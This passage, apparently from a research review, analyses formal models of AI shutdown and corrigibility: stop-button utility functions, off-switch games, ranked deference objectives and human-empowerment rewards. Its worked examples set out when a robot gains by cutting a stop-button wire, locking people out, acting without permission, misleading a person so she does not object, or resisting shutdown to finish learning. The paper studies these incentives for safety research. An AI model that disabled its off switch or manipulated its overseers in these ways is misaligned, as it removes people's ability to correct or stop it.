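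The definition is hard to put into practice. Vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function, and if designers knew that function, they could give it to the AI directly and would have much less need for a stop button. Obedience does not depend on the utility function, but it does require the AI to understand what shutting down means. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network, for example, could be dangerous.

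### Intervening on the wish to stop the AI

A different approach is to reward an AI for responding properly to opposition, whether or not there is any. *Stop button: towards a causal solution* (2021), a post by a LessWrong user called tailcalled, proposes the utility function

U = B_s + V_f.

B is 1 if someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, and V is whatever the AI would otherwise pursue. The subscript s means the modeller makes people try to stop the AI, and f means the modeller makes them not try. The AI gets credit for stopping in the first case and for doing its job in the second.

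Suppose V is 1 if the robot puts boxes in C and 0 otherwise. With a working button, B_s and V_f are both 1, so the total is 2. Cutting the wire lowers B_s to 0 and the total to 1, whether or not the woman actually objects. The robot would also lose a point by working in room A or B, where her button has no effect. Li and Dennis's penalty on power would instead push it toward those rooms. The robot also has no reason to press the button itself regardless of what she wants, because V_f would then fall to 0.

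This score doesn't change with the woman's actual wishes, because it always includes both cases. It treats a person differently from a lock, because the modeller has to identify a variable for whether a human wants to stop the AI, and a lock has no such variable. But somebody must decide whose wishes count. Requiring everybody on Earth to want the AI running would be unrealistic, while counting only people nearby would leave nobody to object in an empty area.

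The post acknowledges several other weaknesses. The AI might monitor people obsessively for signs that they want to stop it, or keep them alive in terrible conditions because only living people can want to press the button. It also has little reason to make its other projects stop when it shuts down. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI shuts down on request but its drones go on to kill everyone, and both terms of the score are still high.

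The sum creates a further problem when V is large. Suppose boxes in C are worth 100 to the robot, and there is a 2 per cent chance that something falls on the button by accident. With the wire intact, V_f is 98 and B_s is 1, so the total is 99. Cutting the wire raises it to 100. The robot would then remove a person's means to resist just to guard against an accident. One remedy is to rank the aims instead of adding them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this by using separate terms for deference and switch access, both of which take strict priority over the task reward.

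### Opposition that the AI provokes

The proposal sets people's wishes independently of what the AI does, but real people usually object because of something it has done. In the comments on *Stop button*, the user So8res imagines an AI that builds dangerous machinery, sees that people are alarmed and then locks them out of the room with the button. The AI reasons that their alarm has ordinary causes, whereas its utility function depends only on wishes set by an outside intervention.

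Tailcalled replies that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If people are already trying to press the button, then what would happen if they tried is what does happen, and a locked room lowers B_s. This reply is correct about the formula. The robot loses a point for cutting the opposed woman's wire, whatever made her want to press the button.

Tailcalled suggested training the AI in simulations where people's wish to stop it doesn't depend on its behaviour. So8res's more difficult objection was that a capable AI might notice that real people do react to it and conclude that it is no longer in training. Its good behaviour in the simulations would then be weak evidence about what it would do next.

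In a follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), tailcalled accepts much of this and gives the example of an AI that orders food for a meetup. In training, people state preferences that aren't affected by what the AI does, so the AI learns to treat their statements as evidence of what they want. If people at a real meetup repeatedly object on ethical grounds just after the AI suggests a dish, the AI can infer that it is causing the objections. It may then ignore them because they differ from the statements it learned to treat as evidence.

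Tailcalled still thinks the method could work for a stop button, because the AI shuts down at the first sign of opposition and has little time to notice the difference. That is plausible, but a stop button handles only the simplest kind of objection. Most people who object to a plan want to change it, and they react repeatedly as it develops.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a related method, which replaces an AI's ordinary training signal with a score for how well each action would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and code-writing language models, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when nobody intervened.

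### Influence on what people want

Non-obstruction can detect a robot that would mislead a woman who opposed it, provided the comparison starts before it misleads her. Judged by her original goal, she ends up with 0 instead of 0.6, so the robot fails the test. It fails even if the woman was in fact content from the start and the robot never needed to mislead anyone. In Turner's example, you ask an AI to help you choose shoes. If you would have ended up with blue shoes whatever you had wanted beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated you.

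The result depends on whether the modeller starts from the woman's goal before or after the robot changes it. Starting from the changed goal gives the same result for the misled and content versions, because in both her button still works and someone with the opposed goal would press it. Starting from her original goal avoids this but, as with Oberman's index, also counts honest persuasion as a loss. Turner sets the question aside by assuming that each person has one true goal.

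Shutdown instructability also rules out some manipulation. According to Carey and Everitt, a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. It could still influence a person's mood, preferences or other instructions if it did enough good to compensate. In their example, even a vigilant person might let an AI continue if it was curing cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power.

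The utility function in *Stop button* instead removes the robot's motive to change whether the woman wants to press the button. Each term already fixes whether she wants to press it, so misleading the opposed woman leaves the robot's score at 2. The robot neither gains nor loses by changing her wish, and the misled and content versions have the same score. V, the robot's ordinary reward, can still give the robot other reasons to mislead her. If part of V came from her approval of the boxes, the robot could earn more by misleading her about what was in them.

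## Off-switch games: a shutdown attempt as evidence of what the human wants

The proposal in *Stop button* gives a robot credit for shutting down when people want it to stop, whatever their reasons. In the off-switch game, their reasons matter because a person who tries to stop a robot probably expects its plan to turn out badly for her. A robot designed to serve her should therefore treat the attempt as evidence against the plan, which gives it its own reason to leave the button working.

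### Three moves and an incentive to wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering a single action. U is the value of that action to the human, and switching the robot off counts as 0. The human knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over what U might be. The robot's goal is to do as well as possible by her standards. It moves first and has three choices:

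- it can act without asking, which gives U;
- it can switch itself off, which gives 0;
- it can announce the action and wait, after which she either lets it proceed, giving U, or switches it off, giving 0.

Let π(U) be the chance that she lets the robot proceed when the action is worth U to her. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average. Without her help, the robot could only choose the better of acting and switching itself off. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

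Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human lets the robot proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore avoids all the harmful cases that acting would allow, and keeps all the beneficial cases that switching off would lose. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem about the value of information, under which free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

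### The robot that wants to use room C

In the example with the boxes, both women value a stopped robot at 0.6. Relative to that, boxes in C are worth −0.6 to the opposed woman and +0.4 to the content one. Waiting means the robot heads for C with the button working, and acting means it cuts the wire first. All figures for the example, including the values below, are illustrative.

| What the robot believes | Act | Switch off | Wait | Best choice |
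|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds that she is content; she never errs | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | Wait |
| 90% likely that she is content; she never errs | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 | Wait |
| 90% likely that she is content; she errs 20% of the time | 0.30 | 0 | 0.276 | Act |
| Certain that she is content; she never errs | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | Act or wait |
| Certain that she is content; she errs 20% of the time | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | Act |

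If the woman is equally likely to be content or opposed, acting is worth half of 0.4 minus half of 0.6, or −0.1. Waiting is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, because she stops the robot only if she is opposed. When the robot is 90 per cent confident that she is content, the incentive to wait shrinks to 0.06, because it has less to learn from her decision.

In the third row, each woman makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time. The robot now expects to do better by cutting the wire. If it is 90 per cent sure the woman is content, it prefers to wait only when her error rate is below one in seven.

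Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a case where overriding a person seems right. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a real problem or respond to it properly.

### Telling a woman from lightning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a model that distinguishes a person switching a robot off from lightning striking it. The difference is whether the stop is related to U. If the modeller replaces the person with a random event that lets the robot proceed with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p · E[U]. That is never more than the robot could get by acting or switching itself off, so it gains nothing by waiting.

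At the even odds in the first row, the woman stops the robot half the time, and leaving her in control is worth 0.2. A lock that jams half the time stops the robot equally often, but heading for C past the lock is worth 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. POWER is the same in both cases.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override).

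π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of letting the robot proceed rises as U rises. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were as random as lightning, and the first is what it gains because her decisions follow her interests. A lock's behaviour doesn't depend on U, so π′ is 0 and only the loss remains.

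The game is therefore a better answer to the second question than a worst-case score, which relies on the modeller's labels. But it only separates informative stops from uninformative ones. A sensor that halted the robot exactly when putting boxes in C would be bad for the woman would be worth the same 0.2 as she is, while a woman who pressed the button at random would be worth no more than the lock.

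### Evidence, not a refusal that binds

In the third row of the table, a press is only weak evidence that the woman is opposed. She presses the button in 26 per cent of such cases: in 18 per cent she is content and presses by mistake, and in 8 per cent she is opposed and presses correctly. A press therefore lowers the probability that she is content from 90 per cent to 69 per cent, and boxes in C are still worth about 0.09 to her on average. The robot would expect ignoring the press to benefit her, so it prefers not to give her the choice.

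A binding refusal holds even when the other party has good reason to think it mistaken. A patient, for example, can refuse an operation even if her surgeon expects her to regret it. The off-switch game has no such rule. It also gives the same payoff U whether the robot acts without asking or gets the human's permission first, so overriding the human isn't a harm in itself. A modeller could add a penalty for bypassing the human, and in the third row any penalty above 0.024 would make the robot wait. Even then, the robot would still weigh the human's refusal against its own confidence.

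On the first question, the robot's incentive depends on what it *believes* the woman in the building wants. Until somebody presses the button, that incentive is the same whether she is content or opposed. The robot's eventual payoff does depend on what she actually wants, because her values define its goal.

Robotics researchers have applied the same idea to other kinds of resistance. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's push on a robot arm as a correction that reveals something about what she wants. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to its planned path when she lets go. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets many kinds of feedback as a person's choices from a set of options. One such choice is to switch a robot off rather than let it do whatever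 it was about to do.

A push can give the robot more information than a button press, because its direction indicates how she wants the plan to change. Repeated objections can also add information. If the woman who errs a fifth of the time objects twice, and her mistakes are independent, the probability that she is content falls to 36 per cent and boxes in C have an expected value of −0.24, so the robot would give way. But if the robot attributed both objections to the same misunderstanding, it would learn little from the second.

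### Different kinds of mistake

In the table, both women err equally often. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the chance of a mistake depend on whether the action is good or bad for the human. They show that five numbers then determine the robot's best choice, whatever the exact shape of its beliefs. The value of waiting is

p₊r₊e₊ + p₋(1 − r₋)e₋.

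Here p₊ is the probability that the action is good for her, and p₋ is 1 − p₊. The chances that she decides correctly in the two cases are r₊ and r₋, and the average values of U are e₊ and e₋. For the third row, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.276. Stopping a robot she would have welcomed lowers the average value of U by 0.072, and failing to stop one she opposes lowers it by 0.012.

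The formula also covers the woman who is too frightened to press the button. She never stops the robot by mistake, so r₊ is 1, but she never stops it when she should, so r₋ is 0. Waiting is then worth as much as acting, so a robot that knows about her fear loses nothing by disabling her button. At even odds, though, the same robot switches itself off because it expects boxes in C to do more harm than good. Her only protection is the robot's doubt about her wishes, and she would lose it if the robot mistook her silence for approval.

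Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite of her real utility function. When she does, she and the robot play a zero-sum game. The model assumes that the robot pursues her real interests, so it opposes her only when she errs. The model therefore can't represent a person who is right about what she wants and faces a robot with a different goal.

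Two later papers model the human's decision as a message. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier Bayesian version because the robot in that version never learns the human's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes in the message both her preferences among the possible acts and a separate shutdown command. The model can therefore represent an order to stop separately from a low opinion of the plan. The robot's objective is still to satisfy her preferences, so it isn't bound to obey the command merely because she gave it.

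### When each side knows something the other doesn't

All these versions assume that the human knows what the action is worth to her, but people worry most about an AI that knows far more than they do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the AI see different things while sharing the same payoff. They find that the AI can then do best by acting without permission, even when the human is perfectly rational.

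In the first example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. On version 1.0, running legacy code is worth 3 and running modern code is worth −5, because it crashes the computer. On version 2.0, running legacy code is worth −1 and running modern code is worth 5.

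If the AI always asks, the human agrees only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The best plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. Under this plan, the AI runs legacy code on version 2.0 in a quarter of cases. In those cases the human loses 1, and she would have refused if the AI had told her what it knew.

A second example shows that trying to protect her by giving her more information can backfire. It has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

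| Her version | Value of running code A | Value of running code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the AI always to ask and for her to agree only when the digit is 2, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI defers less under the best plan. It runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees to otherwise. The average payoff rises to 4/3.

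This happens because asking has become a signal. When the AI asks only about code B, she can infer from its question which code it has, and she now knows enough about her own version to use that fact. Together they can avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case. But a person on version 1.1 loses 2 when the AI has code A, and has no chance to object.

Garber and colleagues find similar reversals when the AI has less information or can send more messages. With one extra message, an AI that always deferred to the human may almost never defer. The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows.

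Garber and colleagues argue that these plans can be worrying even though they maximise the woman's own payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Their results also assume that asking her does not reduce her payoff. In the second row of the earlier table, the incentive to wait is only 0.06, so a delay that reduced her payoff by 0.07 would make the robot act instead of waiting.

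### A robot that is sure it knows best

Everything so far assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human, which *Corrigibility Transformation* describes as a difficult open problem. The robot's incentive to wait also disappears as it becomes certain of U. If it is sure that U is 0.4, waiting is worth 0.4 times the chance that she lets it proceed. This is at most 0.4, the value of acting, and any chance that she presses the switch by mistake makes it lower. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this and don't find it surprising, since a robot that knows exactly what she wants has nothing to learn from her.

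But a robot can be certain and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot maximises a human's reward without knowing what it is. In the paper's example, a safe option is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has put the wrong sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

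The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's values, but none of the values it considers possible would make the safe option better, so it treats her instructions as mistakes. She loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so her average cannot be positive whatever instructions she gives.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no more reason to follow it than any other instruction. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on request, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot prefers a course of action in which the request never arises, if one is available. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down instead of doing useful work. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received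 works only if avoiding the request carries a small penalty. If avoiding the request brings even a small benefit, the faulty robot avoids it.

### Fully updated deference

A related objection concerns a robot that keeps learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, the organisation of AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, to the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour and would take advice on it, but it has no doubts about making paperclips.

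The general argument is that a robot uncertain about a person's values has a reason to defer to her, but an even better reason to learn those values by observing her and then pursue them itself. Once it has learned all it can, her attempts to stop it give it no new information, so it no longer has a reason to defer. A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and act later.

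Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the example starts out 90 per cent sure that the woman in the building is content, but could find out for certain. Finding out and then deciding is worth 0.36, while leaving the decision to a woman who errs a fifth of the time is worth 0.276.

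This outcome is arguably harmless if the robot has correctly learned that she is opposed, because it will stay out of C without being told, and more reliably than she would have stopped it. Carey and Everitt, who defined shutdown instructability, identify conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. For instance, the agent must know what the human has observed, and the human must never request shutdown unnecessarily. Carey's sign error shows that when the learning process itself is faulty, more evidence can make the robot more confident without making it right.

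A second reply is that people always have something new to reveal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might lack some fact about the world that she has, and she might also change her mind. The robot therefore has an incentive to let her switch it off as long as she knows things it doesn't. That incentive weakens as the robot gets better at observing her, and more capable systems are likely to observe people better.

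Designers could also try to keep the robot uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its usefulness, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Giving the robot doubts that no evidence could settle wouldn't help either, because pressing the button couldn't settle them.

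I think the objection succeeds against using a robot's uncertainty about what people want as a safeguard, but not against using it to make the robot helpful. Designers want a stop button mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, including the robot's method of learning values. If that method has failed, an incentive to allow shutdown that depends on it is likely to fail too.

By cutting the wire, the robot loses the value of the information in the woman's decision. If she never errs, it loses 0.2 at even odds and 0.06 when it is 90 per cent confident that she is content. It loses the 0.06 even if she is in fact content and would never have pressed the switch. It loses nothing if it is certain that she is content, and it gains if she errs often enough.

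### Ranking deference above the task

Carey's own suggestion is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that keeps working even if there are serious errors elsewhere in the system. Nayebi instead builds deference into the objective and ranks it above everything else. He argues that no single reward function can satisfy all the usual requirements for corrigibility in every environment, so he uses five separate objectives, in this order:

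1. *Deference*, which is +1 if the AI waits for the human and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access*, which falls if the AI changes the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. *Truthfulness*, which is +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*, a version of attainable utility preservation that uses the AI's beliefs about what it can't observe.
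5. *The task*, which is the ordinary payoff from the off-switch game.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives. The weights are far enough apart that no improvement in the task can make up for a failure of deference. If deference has a weight of 7 and the task a weight of 1, a robot that acts instead of waiting loses 14 on deference and, in the third row of the table, gains 0.024 on the task. It therefore waits, and it would wait even if it were certain that the human was about to make a mistake.

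Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round of the partially observable game and assumes that the task payoff has a known limit and the weights are far enough apart. Under these assumptions, every optimal AI waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells only the truth, avoids irreversible effects and otherwise does its task as well as possible. This holds whatever each side can observe and however often the human errs, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found can't occur. Fully updated deference also stops being a problem, because the AI's reason for waiting doesn't depend on how much it has left to learn.

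This comes closer to treating a press as a binding refusal. But the first objective doesn't depend on the woman's wishes, so the outcome depends on what she does. In the case of the frightened woman at even odds, an off-switch robot that knew about her fear would switch itself off. Nayebi's robot must wait for a decision, and when she doesn't press the button it puts the boxes in C, which is worth −0.1 on average. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. To guarantee that she doesn't lose on average, he has to assume Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance (she stops the AI when she should) and caution (shutdown itself isn't harmful on average).

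A second theorem allows for imperfect training and shows that the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the AI's learned objectives and its planning. The third extends the guarantee to several rounds and to AIs that create other agents, provided those agents inherit the same five objectives.

The assumptions of the third theorem are much more restrictive than they look. It requires the safety margins created by the gaps between the weights to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible payoff. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on low impact, while M is more than four times that weight, because it also includes the larger weights on the three higher objectives. This means γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. (This calculation isn't in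 Nayebi's paper.) Such an AI would value a reward on the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, γ was 0.996. The limit on violations also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the error by more than a billion. The single-round result is unaffected, but the theorem offers little reassurance about AI systems that plan ahead.

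Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every AI that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate these requirements, but checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible. He presents the framework as a guide to what designers should estimate, not as a ready-made solution for current language models.

Strict deference would also require a car to obey a toddler who tries to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and applies the requirements only in specified circumstances, since different responses may be desirable in different situations. That would allow the car to ignore the toddler, but somebody would have to decide in advance whose refusals count and when. Non-obstruction leaves the same choice to the modeller.

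Ranking the objectives improves the answer to the third question. If the robot cuts the wire, the probability that the switch works drops from 1 to 0, so the second objective falls by 1. It falls by the same amount whether the woman is content or opposed, and regardless of what the robot believes about her.

### Persuading her not to press

How the robot leads the woman not to object matters for the fourth question. The earlier robot is 90 per cent sure that she is content and thinks she errs a fifth of the time. If it misleads her so that she never presses the button, its expected value rises from 0.276 to 0.30, the same as if it had cut the wire. If it gives her honest information that prevents her mistakes, the value rises to 0.36. Unlike a robot that seeks POWER, this one has a reason to prefer honesty, because it benefits from her good judgement. A robot that is certain she is content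 has no such reason, since either method gives it 0.40.

Neither the misled woman nor the content one presses the button, so the game gives no way to tell them apart afterwards. A robot that wrongly trusts her judgement will take her silence as approval in both cases. Garber and colleagues also describe how giving a person more information can lower the payoff she shares with the AI if she doesn't consider what the AI's decision to ask might tell her. The AI could then have an incentive to show her less.

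Nayebi's third objective does separate some of these cases, because it scores what the AI told her rather than what she now wants. A robot that lied to the opposed woman about the boxes gets −1, and one that changed her mind with true statements gets +1. But a robot that tells her nothing also gets +1, so it can keep her from objecting by leaving out the fact that would have made her press. Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Whether that objective would block them in the case of the boxes in room C depends on the auxiliary goals the designer chose.

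## Giving humans empowerment through assistance

Nayebi's switch-access objective protects one switch that the designers name in advance. A more general approach is to include a person's empowerment, meaning the influence her actions have on what happens next, in the robot's objective. The robot then preserves or increases that influence without having to be told what she wants.

### Replacing Asimov's laws

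Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Words like "harm" are hard to define for a robot, so they replace each law with a channel capacity:

- *Human empowerment* runs from the human's actions to what she later perceives, and stands in for the law against harm.
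- *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* runs from her actions to what the robot later perceives, and stands in for obedience.
- *Robot empowerment* runs from the robot's actions to what it later perceives, and stands in for self-preservation.

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can pass, but this effect appears only when she is close enough to walk through. Her empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside her, because it gets in her way.

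In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the human comes within a fixed distance, which works something like a stop button. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from her, because its empowerment is zero when it is shut down. Transfer empowerment is higher around the edge of the shutdown zone, where her next move can determine whether the robot keeps running. Salge and Polani point out that if one agent has full control of a shared variable, the other has none. This is one reason they measure transfer from the human to the robot. Rewarding transfer in the opposite direction could encourage the robot to take control away from her.

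### One bit for a stop button

Suppose the robot with the boxes is heading for room C. If the woman presses the button, the robot ends in S, and if she doesn't, the boxes end in C. She can bring about two distinguishable outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the robot cuts the wire, the boxes end in C whatever she does, and her empowerment is 0. (The figures for the example are again illustrative.)

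Cutting the woman's wire lowers her empowerment by the same amount whether she is content, opposed or too frightened to press. The answer to the third question is therefore clearly yes, and the robot doesn't need a list of goals she might have or an estimate of how likely she is to object. If she is opposed, cutting the wire would raise the robot's empowerment from 1.585 to 2 bits but lower human empowerment and transfer empowerment by 1 bit each. A robot that gave all three equal weight would not cut the wire.

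The answer to the first question is no, because the content woman and the opposed woman both have 1 bit. For the second question, a woman in a building where C is locked has 0 bits, because the robot ends in S whatever she does. But as with the worst-case score, the modeller has to decide who counts as an agent. Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot must be able to identify the human, what she can do and what she can perceive.

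Like her POWER, her empowerment depends on where the robot is going, and it is 0 if the robot heads for A. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore head for C, where she can stop it, even if she would be happy with boxes in A.

### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested the idea with real users. They add the human's empowerment to the robot's ordinary reward:

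R = R_original + c · E_human,

where c sets how much her empowerment counts.

Du and colleagues first used a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for her to move. The assistant can move the blocks but isn't told where she wants to go. It simulates 1,000 possible trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. They compared this assistant with others that inferred her goal from her movements. The results below are for a person who starts in the centre with a block on each side.

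| Assistant | She reaches her goal | Average steps when she does |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference works best when the assistant has a short, correct list of goals. When it fails, the assistant puts a block on the square the human wants. She then waits next to the block, and the assistant never learns of its mistake because she does nothing further. In this report's terms, she opposes the outcome but has no means to resist it. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would move the block to give her another square to reach.

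Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so the program instead simulated ten random runs from the lander's current state and measured how widely its final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot had been trained with this measure as a bonus, and 17 per cent of the time when it had not. Players' comments suggested that the bonus made the lander steadier but gave them less control over sideways movement.

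When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing any landing. The player and the copilot steer the same lander, and the bonus measures how controllable the lander is without separating the player's control from the copilot's. A player who keeps trying to descend while the copilot holds the lander up is resisting, but the bonus doesn't drop when she fails.

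Measuring the woman's own empowerment would still leave the problem of how much weight to give it. Suppose the robot gets 1 for boxes in C and c for every step on which her button works. If she is opposed, leaving the wire alone gets it c before she presses, while cutting the wire gets it 1, so c must be above 1 to protect her. Now suppose she is content and the robot can wait at the door of C indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth 100c and finishing the job is worth c + 1, so the robot finishes only if c is below about 0.01. No single weight makes the robot leave the wire alone when she is opposed and finish the job when she is content.

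### Effective empowerment and the determined opponent

The measures so far depend on what a person could do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use what she actually does. Their *effective empowerment* is

E = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ),

where Aₜ is her action at step t and S⁺ is a randomly chosen later state. The mutual information I depends on how she and the robot really behave, with no maximum over other ways she might act. Part of the reason is practical, since a robot can observe only her current behaviour.

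The robot estimates this quantity by learning to predict the future both with and without the human's current action. If the prediction that uses her action gives a much higher probability to what later happens, the action probably made a difference, and the robot gets a higher reward. Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked with a simulated cook trained to imitate people. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored about 91, compared with 69 for one that moved at random and 5 for the method from *AvE*. In another kitchen, it learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself, although a different pot was nearly full.

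Following the cook's lead in this way looks like respect for her choices. The stop button shows where effective empowerment goes wrong. When the robot heads for C and the button works, the outcome depends only on whether the woman presses it. If she presses with probability p, the information her action carries is

I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| The woman and her button | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
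|---|---|---|
| Button works; she always presses | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Button works; she presses 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Button works; she presses half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Button works; she never presses | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Wire cut | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A determined opponent scores as powerless on this measure. She stops the robot every time, but her action is so predictable that observing it adds no information. She gets the same score as the content woman, who never presses the button, and a woman whose button doesn't work. A robot that maximised effective empowerment would lose nothing by cutting the wire to her button. It could even raise her score by confusing her until she pressed at random.

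The result changes if the robot learns from many women without knowing which one it is dealing with. If half of them are opposed and always press, and the others never do, the score is 1 bit. If only a tenth are opposed, it is 0.47 bits. The score then measures how unsure the robot is about this particular woman, so the robot protects the wire less as it gets better at predicting her. The incentive to wait in the off-switch game weakens in a similar way.

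Myers and colleagues also interpret mutual information geometrically, as the distance between her average future and the most different future she could bring about. The two are equal when she chooses her actions to convey as much information as possible, but not when she presses 90 per cent of the time. Her most different future is then the one in which she doesn't press, at a distance of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.47 bits. The geometric picture therefore describes her options better than the mutual information that the robot maximises.

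They do prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. It assumes that the human tends to choose better actions more often, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. If the future counts for enough, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · (her average reward),

where β measures how reliably she chooses well and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some reward on average over many goals. But low effective empowerment doesn't imply a low reward. The determined opponent gets the 0.6 she wants with a score of 0 bits.

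We also can't learn much about any particular person from the average. Myers and colleagues warn that maximising empowerment may conflict with someone's goal when pursuing that goal limits her other options. For example, having a child limits where a family can travel on holiday, but people who want a child wouldn't want an assistant to prevent them from having one to preserve their travel options.

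### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that help people write code. These assistants often keep generating code past the point where the programmer's intent is clear. A programmer who accepts a long suggestion then has to fix the part that doesn't match what she wanted.

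The Empower method starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model estimates how predictable the following text is. The method finds the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that much and stop. If the next few words are obvious, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant can write them for her. When the program could continue in several ways, the assistant should leave the decision to her.

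This is an approximation, because the method uses the uncertainty about the programmer's next word as an upper bound on the information that word carries about the finished program. The training text also came from a language model that stood in for a human programmer.

Ellis and colleagues include accepting and rejecting suggestions among the human's actions in their formal model, but their training objective doesn't use rejections. The assistant learns to reproduce text that the programmer wrote, which the researchers assume she would have accepted. They use rejections only to evaluate the assistant after training.

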